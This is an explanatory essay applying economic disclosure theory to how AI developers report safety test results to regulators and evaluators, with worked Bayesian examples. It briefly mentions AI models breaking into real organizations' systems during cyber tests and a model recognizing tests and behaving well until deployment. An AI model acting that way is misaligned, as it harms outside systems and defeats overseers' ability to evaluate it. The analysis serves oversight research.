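# Strategic disclosure by AI developers to safety regulators and evaluators

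## What is the game between an AI developer and those who check its safety?

Strategic disclosure means choosing which true information to reveal or withhold to influence someone else's decision. It matters for AI safety because the company that builds an AI model usually also tests it for dangerous behavior, and then decides which results regulators, outside evaluators and the public get to see. Economists have studied such situations for more than forty years, mostly with other industries in mind. They treat them as games, in which each side acts on what it wants and what it expects the other to do.

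An episode from the summer of 2026 has most of the elements of this game. On July 30 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents, involving six runs. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. There was at least one other, from January. Anthropic reported that its automated search had missed the set of transcripts containing it, which staff found in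 August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Outsiders saw six of about 141,000 runs. Anthropic defined the pool of runs and searched it, and nobody else could check either step. Nothing here shows that Anthropic hid anything, and it published the six runs itself even though they were embarrassing.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The sender is the party that holds evidence and wants a particular decision, here the AI developer. The receiver is the party that sees what the sender shows and then decides or advises. The receiver may be a regulator or an evaluator. A regulator is a public body that can allow, restrict or withdraw a model. An evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's own tests.

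Many evaluators have no decision-making power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a report published that August, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low but judged that the company's models had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR could only publish that opinion. Such opinions can still have an effect. After reviewing an earlier report, from February, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines the review anticipated. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does not certify models either. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, the institute judged the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

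The model is safe or unsafe, and nobody knows for certain which. The developer chooses and runs tests, looks at the results and then decides which to show. The receiver sees the results it is shown, revises its view of the model and acts.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this game, building on a 1981 model by the economist Paul Milgrom. The sender privately observes the true state of the world, a number θ, and N separate results. Each result is a noisy sign of θ, and high results are likelier when θ is high. The sender may show the receiver at most K of these results. The receiver then picks an action *a*, also a number. The sender's payoff is *a*, so it wants the highest possible action, whatever the value of θ. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², a penalty that grows with the square of its error, so it does best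 by choosing its average estimate of θ.

K, the number of results a developer can show, can be smaller than N, the number it has, because the receiver has limited time to read or because resources for verifying results are limited. The two numbers help distinguish two ways of misleading without lying: concealment, which is showing fewer results than one could, and selection, which is showing the most favorable results from a larger pool. A developer with three results and room for three can only conceal, and any result it withholds will leave a visible gap. With fifty results and room for three, it can fill every slot with favorable results, and its submission will look complete.

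It is somewhat exaggerated to assume that a developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe. AI companies employ people who worry about the safety of their models, and a catastrophe would hurt the company too. The assumption is still useful because it shows roughly the minimum a regulator can learn without having to judge anyone's character.

The game also simplifies the receiver's side. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers and a regulator that can ask for voluntary pledges, publish an advisory, require safety reports, commission an audit, impose a fine, open an emergency investigation or do nothing. Below, "approval" means whichever decision the developer hopes for, which may just be that the regulator leaves it alone. Evaluators also need access. During METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company could decline individual requests (Brinsa,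 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). An evaluator in that position has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

The game depends on both what each side knows and what it wants. To keep their laboratory experiment clean, Farina and colleagues assume that both sides know N and K, but they acknowledge that in many real settings the receiver may not know N. An AI regulator will often not know it, because most testing by developers is hidden, meaning that outsiders cannot see it unless told. (Testing is observable when outsiders see both its course and its results.) Casar's question about the 141,006 runs was in effect about N. The model also assumes that the sender knows all its own results, but in the fourth incident Anthropic did not.

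### The developer's four choices

A developer can influence the outcome at four points, and only the last of them is disclosure in the ordinary sense.

The game begins when the developer chooses which tests to run. A model may be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly even between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much help a model could give in the others. A developer can therefore avoid having unfavorable results to hide by testing only where it expects good ones.

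Testers must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by wording prompts well, supplying software tools, training the model further on the kind of task in question, and getting around its safeguards. UK AISI conceded that its own methods were still far from the most that a well-motivated actor could achieve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of twelve companies with published safety policies stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Developers present their tests in a model report, also known as a system card, but readers often cannot tell how hard the developer tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports on chemical and biological risks and found that a detailed list of elicitation conditions was among the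 less well-developed items in every one.

The developer also decides when to stop testing. UK AISI described an explicit rule for this, under which quick automated tests come first and concerning or surprising findings lead to slower, more intensive work. A developer that wants approval could follow the same schedule for a different purpose, stopping after a reassuring result and testing again after a worrying one to get a better score.

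The developer's last choice is what to show and to whom. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public and a private version. Brinsa reports that in the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both statements can be honest, but someone who read only the public version would be more confident than the company was that the speed-up was below two. Outsiders who grade the industry depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. For one set of grades, described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies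 did not answer the accompanying survey.

### Evidence, assertion and commitment

Verifiable evidence consists of results that a sender can withhold but not forge. By contrast, a developer that always wants approval would assert that its model was safe whether or not it was, so a regulator that understands this learns nothing from the assertion. Casar made much the same complaint about Anthropic's statement that its production safeguards would have prevented the three incidents, calling it "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs". When a developer can prove its results, silence also becomes informative. Receivers read silence as bad news until every sender discloses, a process economists call unraveling.

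A developer that cannot lie to an evaluator can still mislead it. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) analyzes a game in which the sender must tell the truth but may leave some of it out, and cannot prove which test it chose. Similarly, a developer can report a genuine low score on a test of dangerous capabilities while the evaluator cannot see how much effort went into the test.

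Some evidence can be verified by only some receivers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR had seen that evidence, but everyone else has only METR's assertion about it, though METR has less to gain than Anthropic.

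The game also depends on whether the developer has committed itself in advance. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender (here, the developer) publicly chooses a test and cannot hide or alter the result. At the other extreme, the sender decides everything privately and picks what to show afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a case in between, which is probably closer to AI than either extreme. The sender publicly commits to one test, then can run more in private and show whichever of the extra results it likes. The receiver (here, the regulator or evaluator) does not know how many extra tests the sender is able to run.

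Nine of the twelve AI developers in METR's comparison committed to when or how often they would evaluate their models. All twelve also kept the right to update their policies, and developers do use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. There can be good reasons to revise a policy in such a fast-moving field, but a developer is only weakly bound by a policy it can rewrite. It is more strongly bound by a statute such as California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

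### A running example

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe. The regulator's prior, its probability that the model is safe before seeing any evidence, is 0.5. Its posterior is that probability after seeing the evidence. The regulator approves the model if the posterior is at least 0.8, the approval threshold. The developer gets a payoff of 1 if the regulator approves and 0 if not, whether or not the model is safe.

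The regulator's threshold for approval depends on how much it would lose by approving an unsafe model. Suppose approving a safe model is worth 1, approving an unsafe one is worth −4, and refusing is worth 0. If the model is safe with probability *p*, approval is worthwhile when *p* ≥ 4(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.8. Without evidence, the regulator puts *p* at 0.5 and refuses.

Now the developer runs a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the probability of a safe model that passes, divided by the probability of any model that passes:

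P(safe | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If fifty of a hundred models are safe, and 45 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones pass, then 45 of the 55 that pass are safe. The regulator therefore approves a model that passes. Only 5 of the 45 that fail are safe, so the posterior probability that a failing model is safe is about 0.11, and the regulator would refuse it.

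The figure of 0.82 assumes that the developer ran the test once and had no choice about reporting the result. If it could have run the test several times and reported only a pass, an unsafe model had several chances to produce one, so its probability of yielding a pass is higher than 0.2. Even if a safe model were certain to yield a pass, the regulator should refuse once that probability exceeds 0.25, which is only slightly higher.

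### How AI tests differ from drug trials

Most of this theory comes from work on drug approval, accounting and scientific publishing. In accounting and finance, the sender is typically a firm with figures to release. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes a trial in which a researcher with private information wants an evaluator to approve a finding. The researcher can be selective about which subjects enter the trial, which of them receive the treatment, or which results to report. Much of this carries over to AI, but three differences affect almost every result.

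AI tests can be repeated faster than drug trials, which need patients and often take years. UK AISI says its light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, though tests that need human experts or volunteers are slower. Repetition can give a regulator strong evidence that a model is safe, provided the regulator sees every test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a deliberately naive case in which a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has undesirable objectives, and a misaligned model misbehaves on 1% of tasks. A thousand tests without misbehavior multiply the odds of misalignment by 0.99 to the power of 1,000, bringing them below 1 in 20,000. But a developer that chooses which results to share could run 1,100 tests on a misaligned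 model, leave out the eleven or so in which it misbehaves, and still hand over more than a thousand clean results.

After a bad result, the developer can also retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards and test again, whereas a drug that fails its trial remains the same molecule. UK AISI rightly counts such fixes among the benefits of outside testing, but they make it harder to judge whether omitting an earlier failure is fair. The failure may apply only to a model that no longer exists, in which case leaving it out is fair, or the fix may have taught the model little more than how to pass that particular test.

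Finally, scores depend on elicitation. A developer benefits from a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, so careless testing helps it. Similarly, a drug company may gain by not looking very hard for side effects, although a careless trial of whether its drug works would mostly damage its own application. UK AISI warns of the opposite error, in which testers overestimate a model because they use the same tasks to develop their elicitation and to measure the result.

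The strategic player considered here is the company, though a model may also act strategically under test, for instance by recognizing the test and behaving well until deployment. Kovařík and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to their own naive calculation.

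## If a developer can prove its results, why would it hide any?

Under certain conditions, a developer that can prove its results gains nothing by hiding them, because a skeptical regulator will assume the worst about whatever is missing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981. Yet firms in most industries do withhold results, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, treats the failure of unraveling as one of three key theoretical issues. Most explanations start from a condition of the argument that does not hold.

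### How silence unravels

Suppose a test gives a model a safety score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, with 5 the safest. The developer knows the score and can either prove it or say nothing. The regulator imposes lighter restrictions when it expects a higher score, and the developer wants the lightest restrictions possible.

If every developer stays silent, the regulator expects the average score, 3, from each of them. A developer with a 4 or a 5 does better by proving it. Once those developers disclose, the silent ones have scores of 1, 2 or 3, and the regulator expects a 2. Now a developer with a 3 does better by proving it. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the developers with a 2 disclose as well. Only the 1s stay silent, and the regulator can infer their score from their silence.

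Nobody has to go through these rounds in practice, since both sides can work out in advance where they end. The result also does not depend much on the number of possible scores. Smith gives a general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. A developer hides its score only if the score is no higher than what the regulator expects from a silent developer. The regulator expects the average of the hidden scores, and an average can be as high as the highest score in the group only if all the scores are equal. So developers can hide only the lowest possible score.

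The argument holds only under several conditions. The regulator must know that the developer has a score and be able to check it. Showing the score must not itself burden the developer. The regulator must know which way the developer wants to shift the regulator's beliefs, and the developer must benefit from every shift in that direction. The regulator must also be suspicious enough of silence, and people in laboratory experiments often are not.

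AI developers only partly meet the condition that results can be checked. An evaluator that reads a test's records can confirm that some model got some score, but the public uses a product that may have changed since. *Silent Updates* (2026), which examined how providers document and change their deployed models, reports that no provider in its sample offered a verifiable link between the model customers use and the one in the published evaluation. Proving that a result is recent can also be a problem. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) show that if certifying the age of information costs anything at all, and there is no limit to how old the information can be, some holders of old information will not certify its age, because the older information is, the less anyone gains by proving that it is slightly fresher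 than the rest.

The condition that every improvement must be worth something fails when the regulator can only approve or reject and is optimistic to begin with. In the running example, the approval threshold is 0.8, and safe models pass the test with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.2. If the prior is 0.9 instead of 0.5 and no developer shows its result, the regulator's belief stays at 0.9 and it approves every model. Developers whose models passed have no reason to disclose their results, since they already have approval. Among a hundred models, 17 fail the test, and 8 of those are unsafe. A regulator that saw all the results would stop all 17, since only about 53% of them are safe, but here it stops none. Developers with passing results might publish them anyway and so expose the rest, but nothing forces them to.

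With the original prior of 0.5, the regulator refuses silent developers and the difficulty disappears. So unraveling works better where a developer must win approval than where it may release a model unless the regulator intervenes. For AI, the second arrangement has been more common.

### When the regulator cannot tell whether a test exists

A developer can hide a result by saying that it has none to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In Dye's model, a manager may not have the information and cannot prove that they lack it. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news, so they treat silence less harshly than they would if they knew the manager had the information.

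Say that a safety score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and that it exists with probability *p*. The regulator judges each model by the score it expects. Developers with scores below some cut-off *T* stay silent, together with those that have no score. The untested models average 1/2 and the hidden scores average *T*/2, so the regulator's estimate for a silent developer is

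[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

A developer whose score is exactly *T* must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so this estimate has to equal *T*. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

When *p* is 0.75, the root is 0.5 and the cut-off is 1/3. Of 100 developers, 25 have no score. Of the 75 that have one, 25 score below 1/3 and hide it. The regulator rates all 50 silent developers at 1/3. A developer with a score of 0.05 gains a lot, while developers that really have no result lose, because their models would on average have scored 0.5.

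| Probability that a score exists | Developers hide scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Even when the regulator is 99% sure that a score exists, developers can hide the worst 9% of scores, which are the ones a safety regulator most wants to see. But Smith points out that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that any pattern of hiding could justify, so a regulator that knows *p* can reach the right estimate by assuming the least favorable pattern.

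How well Dye's explanation fits AI depends on the test. Smith doubts that it fits earnings forecasts, asking how a firm could fail to know something worthwhile about its own earnings. One could ask the same about a leading AI developer and its model's hacking ability, especially if the developer has promised in its own policy to test for it. For such standard tests, *p* is probably close to 1. For unusual tests, or tests of models that the company uses only internally, an outsider may have little idea whether the company has results.

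Developers can also choose not to look for information, whereas in Dye's model chance determines who has it. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studies a sender that learns in secret and has a limited ability to misreport. In equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as possible and learns everything the sender found. This is encouraging, but it is not enough for a regulator if the developer learned very little.

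Outside testing could remove some of the ambiguity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements that let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the evaluator's work. In Dye's terms, this raises *p* to nearly 1 for that assessment, so a blocked report would look bad. The paper also warns that people would have a false sense of security if they took participation as a sign that a developer's practices are adequate. Unraveling depends on people being suspicious, and this would make them trusting instead.

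At present, even an outside evaluator's silence is hard to interpret, because the evaluator may have found nothing or the developer may have stopped it from publishing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all twelve companies it reviewed a zero on whether they commit to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### When disclosure is costly

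Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 gave a different explanation. In their models, the regulator knows that the developer has a result, but the developer loses something by showing it, such as the money spent on an audit or an advantage over competitors.

Suppose scores still range from 0 to 1, every developer has one, and disclosing it has a cost equivalent to 0.3 points. Developers below a cut-off *T* stay silent, and the regulator rates them at *T*/2. A developer at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *T* − 0.3 = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 0.6 and a rating of 0.3 for silence. A developer with a score of 0.55 would get only 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though its score is above average. This would not happen in Dye's model, where developers always reveal above-average results. If the disclosure cost reaches 0.5, no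 developer discloses.

Developers as a group gain nothing from these costs. The regulator's ratings average 0.5 whatever the developers do, because correct estimates are not too high or too low on average. But 40% of developers pay 0.3 each to disclose, so the average payoff is only 0.38. As Smith notes, a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. That commitment would hurt the regulator, so developers' general enthusiasm for voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to how much disclosure there should be.

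Publishing AI test results can do harm. A detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens could help someone misuse it, and details of research methods could help a competitor, which is why Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that rivals might race to keep up if they learned that a company was devoting much more computing power to AI research. The paper also predicts that developers will be reluctant to reveal stress tests that show weak safeguards. Unraveling is supposed to overcome this second kind of reluctance, which arises because the results are unfavorable rather than because disclosure itself would do harm.

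Most of these costs come from publishing the results. A confidential report to a regulator mainly takes staff time and carries some risk of a leak. The condition of free disclosure therefore fails for public model reports but comes fairly close to holding for reports to a regulator that can keep secrets. So "we cannot publish this" is a weak reason for withholding a result from such a regulator.

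### Why some developers reveal bad news

In both models, senders hide results below a cut-off, but real firms do not behave so neatly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) offers an explanation that includes both models as special cases. Each sender has its own cost of disclosure, which the receiver cannot see. A sender discloses if the value of its news, minus this cost, is at least as high as the rating it would get by staying silent. If the cost is zero for everyone, the result is unraveling. If it is the same positive amount for everyone, the result is the Jovanovic and Verrecchia model. If it is zero for some senders and infinite for others, the result is Dye's model, because an infinite cost prevents disclosure just as having no information does.

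The cost of disclosure can also be negative, meaning that the sender gains something from disclosing besides a better rating. For instance, it may avoid a penalty for silence. In the model, a legal duty to disclose is a very large negative cost. A sender with a negative cost may reveal a result worse than the receiver would assume from silence, but a sender whose cost is zero or more never does.

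Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies published an earnings forecast. They measured earnings by how far they differed from analysts' expectations, in standard deviations. The estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.77 standard deviations, with a spread of 4.03. Under the bell-shaped distribution of costs that they assume, roughly a third of firms had a negative cost. The fitted probability of a forecast is about 30% for a firm whose later earnings fall one standard deviation short of expectations, and about 38% for a firm that beats them by as much. The difference is small partly because managers can only partly foresee their earnings. Investors rated silent firms just 0.11 standard deviations below expectations.

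So where senders' reasons for silence vary widely and outsiders cannot see them, silence is only weak evidence of bad results. AI developers may well be in this situation. The 2025 review of twelve companies' safety frameworks scored their commitments to share evaluation results from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, OpenAI at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. These companies have broadly similar secrets to protect, but evidently weigh the costs and benefits of sharing differently.

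The estimates do not carry over directly to AI because they assume that a firm's cost of disclosure is unrelated to its news. Bertomeu and colleagues find that without this assumption, the data no longer determine the size of the costs. For dangerous capabilities, the cost and the news are surely related, since the details of a more alarming result could do more harm. A developer therefore has the best excuse to withhold the results that give the regulator most reason to worry.

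Still, the model helps interpret cases such as Anthropic's publication of its models' break-ins. A developer may reveal bad news because it fears being sued for silence or wants a reputation for candor. Smith mentions both as motives for companies. Either motive can make disclosure worthwhile for one incident and not for the next, so a few embarrassing disclosures don't show that a developer has disclosed everything embarrassing.

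Positive disclosure costs do not always prevent unraveling, either. In an example from Bertomeu and colleagues, news follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal curve. The average of the news below any cut-off is then at least one unit worse than the cut-off itself, so a sender at the cut-off gains at least one unit by disclosing. If disclosure costs less than that, everybody discloses, because silence is too dangerous when the worst possibilities are very bad. The same effect may not hold for AI, even though its worst possibilities are catastrophic, because the most a regulator can usually do to a silent developer is refuse or withdraw the model. That limits how much the developer has to fear from being suspected of something worse.

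### When audiences want different things

So far we have assumed that the developer wants to appear as safe as possible. But AI developers speak to several audiences at once. A high score on a hacking test may worry a regulator and impress an investor, who sees a more capable product. A reader who does not know which audience matters more to the developer cannot tell which results it would want to hide.

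Suppose the hacking score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and everyone knows that the developer has it. Half of all developers care mainly about regulators and want to appear weak at hacking, and half care mainly about investors and want to appear strong. Outsiders cannot tell them apart. The first group hides scores above 0.5, and the second hides scores below 0.5. These hidden scores average 0.75 and 0.25 respectively, so the average over all silent developers is 0.5, the same as if nobody had hidden anything. Half of all results stay hidden and the public learns nothing from the silence, even though disclosure is free.

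A developer may also stay silent because it dislikes risk and does not know what its audience wants. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, model firms in this position. Some stay silent because silence makes their payoff depend less on the audience's preferences. The more a firm dislikes risk, the less it discloses. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, study products with several qualities and customers with different tastes. For some combinations of tastes, firms may prefer to reveal nothing whether their products are good or bad, even when disclosure is free.

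A developer may also hide results because its competitors would see them. Smith distinguishes news that is good only for the firm, such as a cheaper way of making its product, from news that is also good for its rivals, such as strong demand for the kind of product they all sell. Firms have reason to publish the first kind, which may discourage competitors, and to withhold the second. An AI result can be either kind. Proof of a large lead might discourage a rival, but proof that a training method works well shows the rival what to try next.

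The condition that outsiders know the direction of bias therefore fails for public statements about capabilities. It holds better for tests of whether safeguards work, because regulators and customers both want a good result. It also holds better for confidential reports to a regulator, because the developer has no reason to use them to impress investors.

### Warnings between rival labs

A developer may even want to look more alarmed than it is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, models two competing AI labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence of danger. A lab that frightens its rival into slowing down gains ground, so the rival has reason to suspect that the evidence overstates the risk.

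To illustrate the suspicion with invented numbers, suppose both labs start with a 10% probability that a serious danger is close. If honest warning signs appear in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% where it is not, a warning raises the probability to 50%. Now suppose the lab giving the warning can pick the most frightening results from a large set of tests, so it can produce an equally convincing warning in every dangerous case and half of the harmless ones. The probability after a warning is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. If the rival would act only above 40%, it ignores the warning even when the danger is real.

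In the ICML model, selective disclosure of this kind undermines trust in shared evidence. The model also includes what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set the risk threshold for action too high, with the result that even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. Proof alone may therefore not be enough in such a race. Revealing more about capabilities would not necessarily help either, because in an earlier model, from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the danger.

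In the ICML model, a warning is as credible as possible only if the rival can come close to verifying the evidence itself. Labs are unlikely to give each other that access. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could check a warning without passing on the details, and has less to gain from exaggerating it. But evaluators care about their reputations. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) analyzes an adviser that holds verifiable facts and wants to seem unbiased. Unless it commits to what it will disclose, such an adviser may withhold true and useful facts. An evaluator that does not want to seem alarmist could likewise withhold a genuine warning, which is a reason to settle what it must report before the evaluation starts.

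## What can a regulator learn from the best results out of many?

Unraveling depends on the regulator finding silence suspicious, but a developer with more results than it can show does not need to stay silent. What the regulator can learn then depends on how many results the developer had to choose from.

Milgrom's 1981 model covered this case. In 1990 the economists Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty studied a version in which the sender can show only one result, which is either good or bad. Farina and colleagues allow for more results and more grades. In the equilibrium they focus on, the developer shows its K best results, and the regulator assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. There are other equilibria, such as one in which nobody discloses anything because the regulator would take any disclosure as a sign of danger. But Farina and colleagues prove that whenever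 better evidence gets a better response, the outcome is the same as in the first equilibrium.

### One grade out of N

In the version that Farina and colleagues tested in the laboratory, each result is a grade. In AI terms, a safe model gets an A, B, C or D with probabilities of 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%. For an unsafe model, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. As in the running example, the prior is 0.5 and the approval threshold is 0.8.

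If the developer runs one test and shows an A, the posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and the regulator approves. If the developer instead runs two tests and shows the better grade, an A means only that at least one of the two grades was an A. Safe models get at least one A with probability 1 − 0.55² = 70%, and unsafe ones with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so the posterior is 79% and the regulator refuses approval.

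For any number of tests, the posterior after an A is

P(safe | best grade is A) = (1 − 0.55ᴺ) / [(1 − 0.55ᴺ) + (1 − 0.9ᴺ)].

| Tests run (N) | Safe models that can show an A | Unsafe models that can show an A | Posterior if the best grade is A | Posterior if the best grade is B | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% | 56% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 70% | 19% | 79% | 40% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 91% | 34% | 73% | 17% | 0.59 |
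| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% | 0.8% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% | 0.05 |

The last column gives the correlation between the truth and the judgment of a regulator that knows N and reasons correctly. When the developer has fifty results to choose from, it can show an A for almost every model, so seeing an A barely changes the regulator's prior estimate.

A regulator that ignored selection would keep approving every model that showed an A. With ten tests per model, it would approve 65% of unsafe models instead of 10%. Out of a hundred models, half of them safe, it would approve about 50 safe ones and 33 unsafe ones, even though every A it saw was genuine.

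A regulator that knows N avoids this mistake by refusing every developer. That hurts developers of safe models, whose chance of approval falls from 45% when everyone runs one test to zero when everyone runs ten. They would benefit from a way to prove that they ran only one test, which is part of the appeal of preregistration.

Doubt about N weakens the evidence nearly as much as a large N does. If the regulator thinks the developer ran either one test or ten, Bayes' rule implies that it can approve based on an A only if it is at least 97% sure the developer ran one. Few outsiders could be that sure about hidden testing, since a developer might privately try many variants of a model on a public leaderboard before publishing one score. Farina and colleagues also analyze a simple case in which only the sender knows N, and find that their main predictions still hold.

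### When a little selection helps

Informativeness in the table rises from 0.48 to 0.59 and then falls. Farina and colleagues explain such a rise by two opposing effects. The imitation effect is that extra tries help an unsafe model produce a good grade, which makes good grades less convincing. The revelation effect is that extra tries also make a safe model less likely to get only poor grades, which makes a poor grade stronger evidence that the model is unsafe. A B from a single test is slightly favorable, with a 56% posterior probability that the model is safe. A B as the best of ten means that the model is almost certainly unsafe, because only about one safe model in 400 gets no A in ten tests. The revelation effect is stronger at first, but once nearly all unsafe models can show an A, poor grades hardly ever appear and the effect adds little.

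Whether seeing the best of several results helps a regulator depends on what it would do without evidence. A regulator that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad approves a model if its posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 50%. It wrongly judges 30% of models if it sees one random grade, 22% if it sees the best of four, and 33% if it sees the best of ten. But the regulator in the running example, whose threshold is 0.8, gains nothing from seeing the best of four. It learns more about which models are unsafe, but it would have refused those anyway, and no result is now strong enough for it to approve a model. So mild selection can help a regulator that allows models by default but would hurt one that demands proof of safety. Unraveling, by contrast, works better when the developer must win approval.

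Letting the developer show three results instead of one makes a large difference. Predicted informativeness is 0.70 if the developer has three results and shows them all. It rises to 0.85 if the developer shows the best three of ten, but falls to 0.24 if it shows the best three of fifty. With the threshold at 0.8, a regulator that sees three random grades can approve 64% of safe models while approving 7% of unsafe ones. If it sees the best three of ten and requires three As, it approves 90% of safe models and still only 7% of unsafe ones. The regulator can rely on three As as long as the developer has no more than seventeen results. If the developer can show only one result, the regulator can rely on an A only when the developer has no other results.

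Even a large share of the results can be uninformative. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, a developer with 1,100 test runs can show a thousand clean ones, about 91% of the total, whether or not its model is misaligned. A regulator would learn essentially nothing from them, even if it knew the total. How much it can learn depends on whether an unsafe model would be unlikely to produce enough good results to fill the available slots.

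For the same reason, N is not simply the number of runs. The model assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the AI model is safe. If a developer repeats the same test under the same conditions and gets almost the same score each time, fifty runs give it little to select from. It has much more to select from if the runs use different prompts, sets of tools or versions of the AI model.

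### Bell curves and ceilings

In this example, the best three of ten grades are more useful to the regulator than three random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) makes the general comparison between the highest results from a larger pool and the same number of random results. It finds that selection always helps the decision-maker when the data meet one condition and always hurts when they meet the opposite condition.

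A regulator can sometimes judge a model more accurately from the best of ten scores than from one random score. Suppose each score is the model's true safety plus luck, and that luck follows a normal bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 points too high, and a regulator that knows this can subtract 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, because very lucky scores are rare under a bell curve and so the best score varies little from one set of ten to another. Suppose also that unsafe models have a true score of 0 and safe ones a true score of 2. If the regulator sees one random score and sets its cut-off to let through 10% of unsafe models, it wrongly refuses 24% of safe ones. If it sees the best of ten and raises its cut-off until it again lets through 10% of unsafe models, it wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of safe ones.

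If luck instead follows an exponential distribution, in which each additional point of luck is rarer by the same factor, the best results are further apart than ordinary scores. The same calculation then gives the opposite result, and the share of safe models that the regulator wrongly refuses rises from 26% to 45%.

Selected results are more informative when extreme good luck becomes rare fast enough and bad luck is common enough to be worth removing. An earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018) gives the exact condition for scores of this kind. It uses the ratio of the probability density of luck at each level to the probability of having that much luck or less. Selection helps if the logarithm of this ratio curves downward, and harms if it curves upward and luck has no upper limit. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between the two cases. There, selection only adds a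 constant to the score, so a regulator that knows N can undo it completely.

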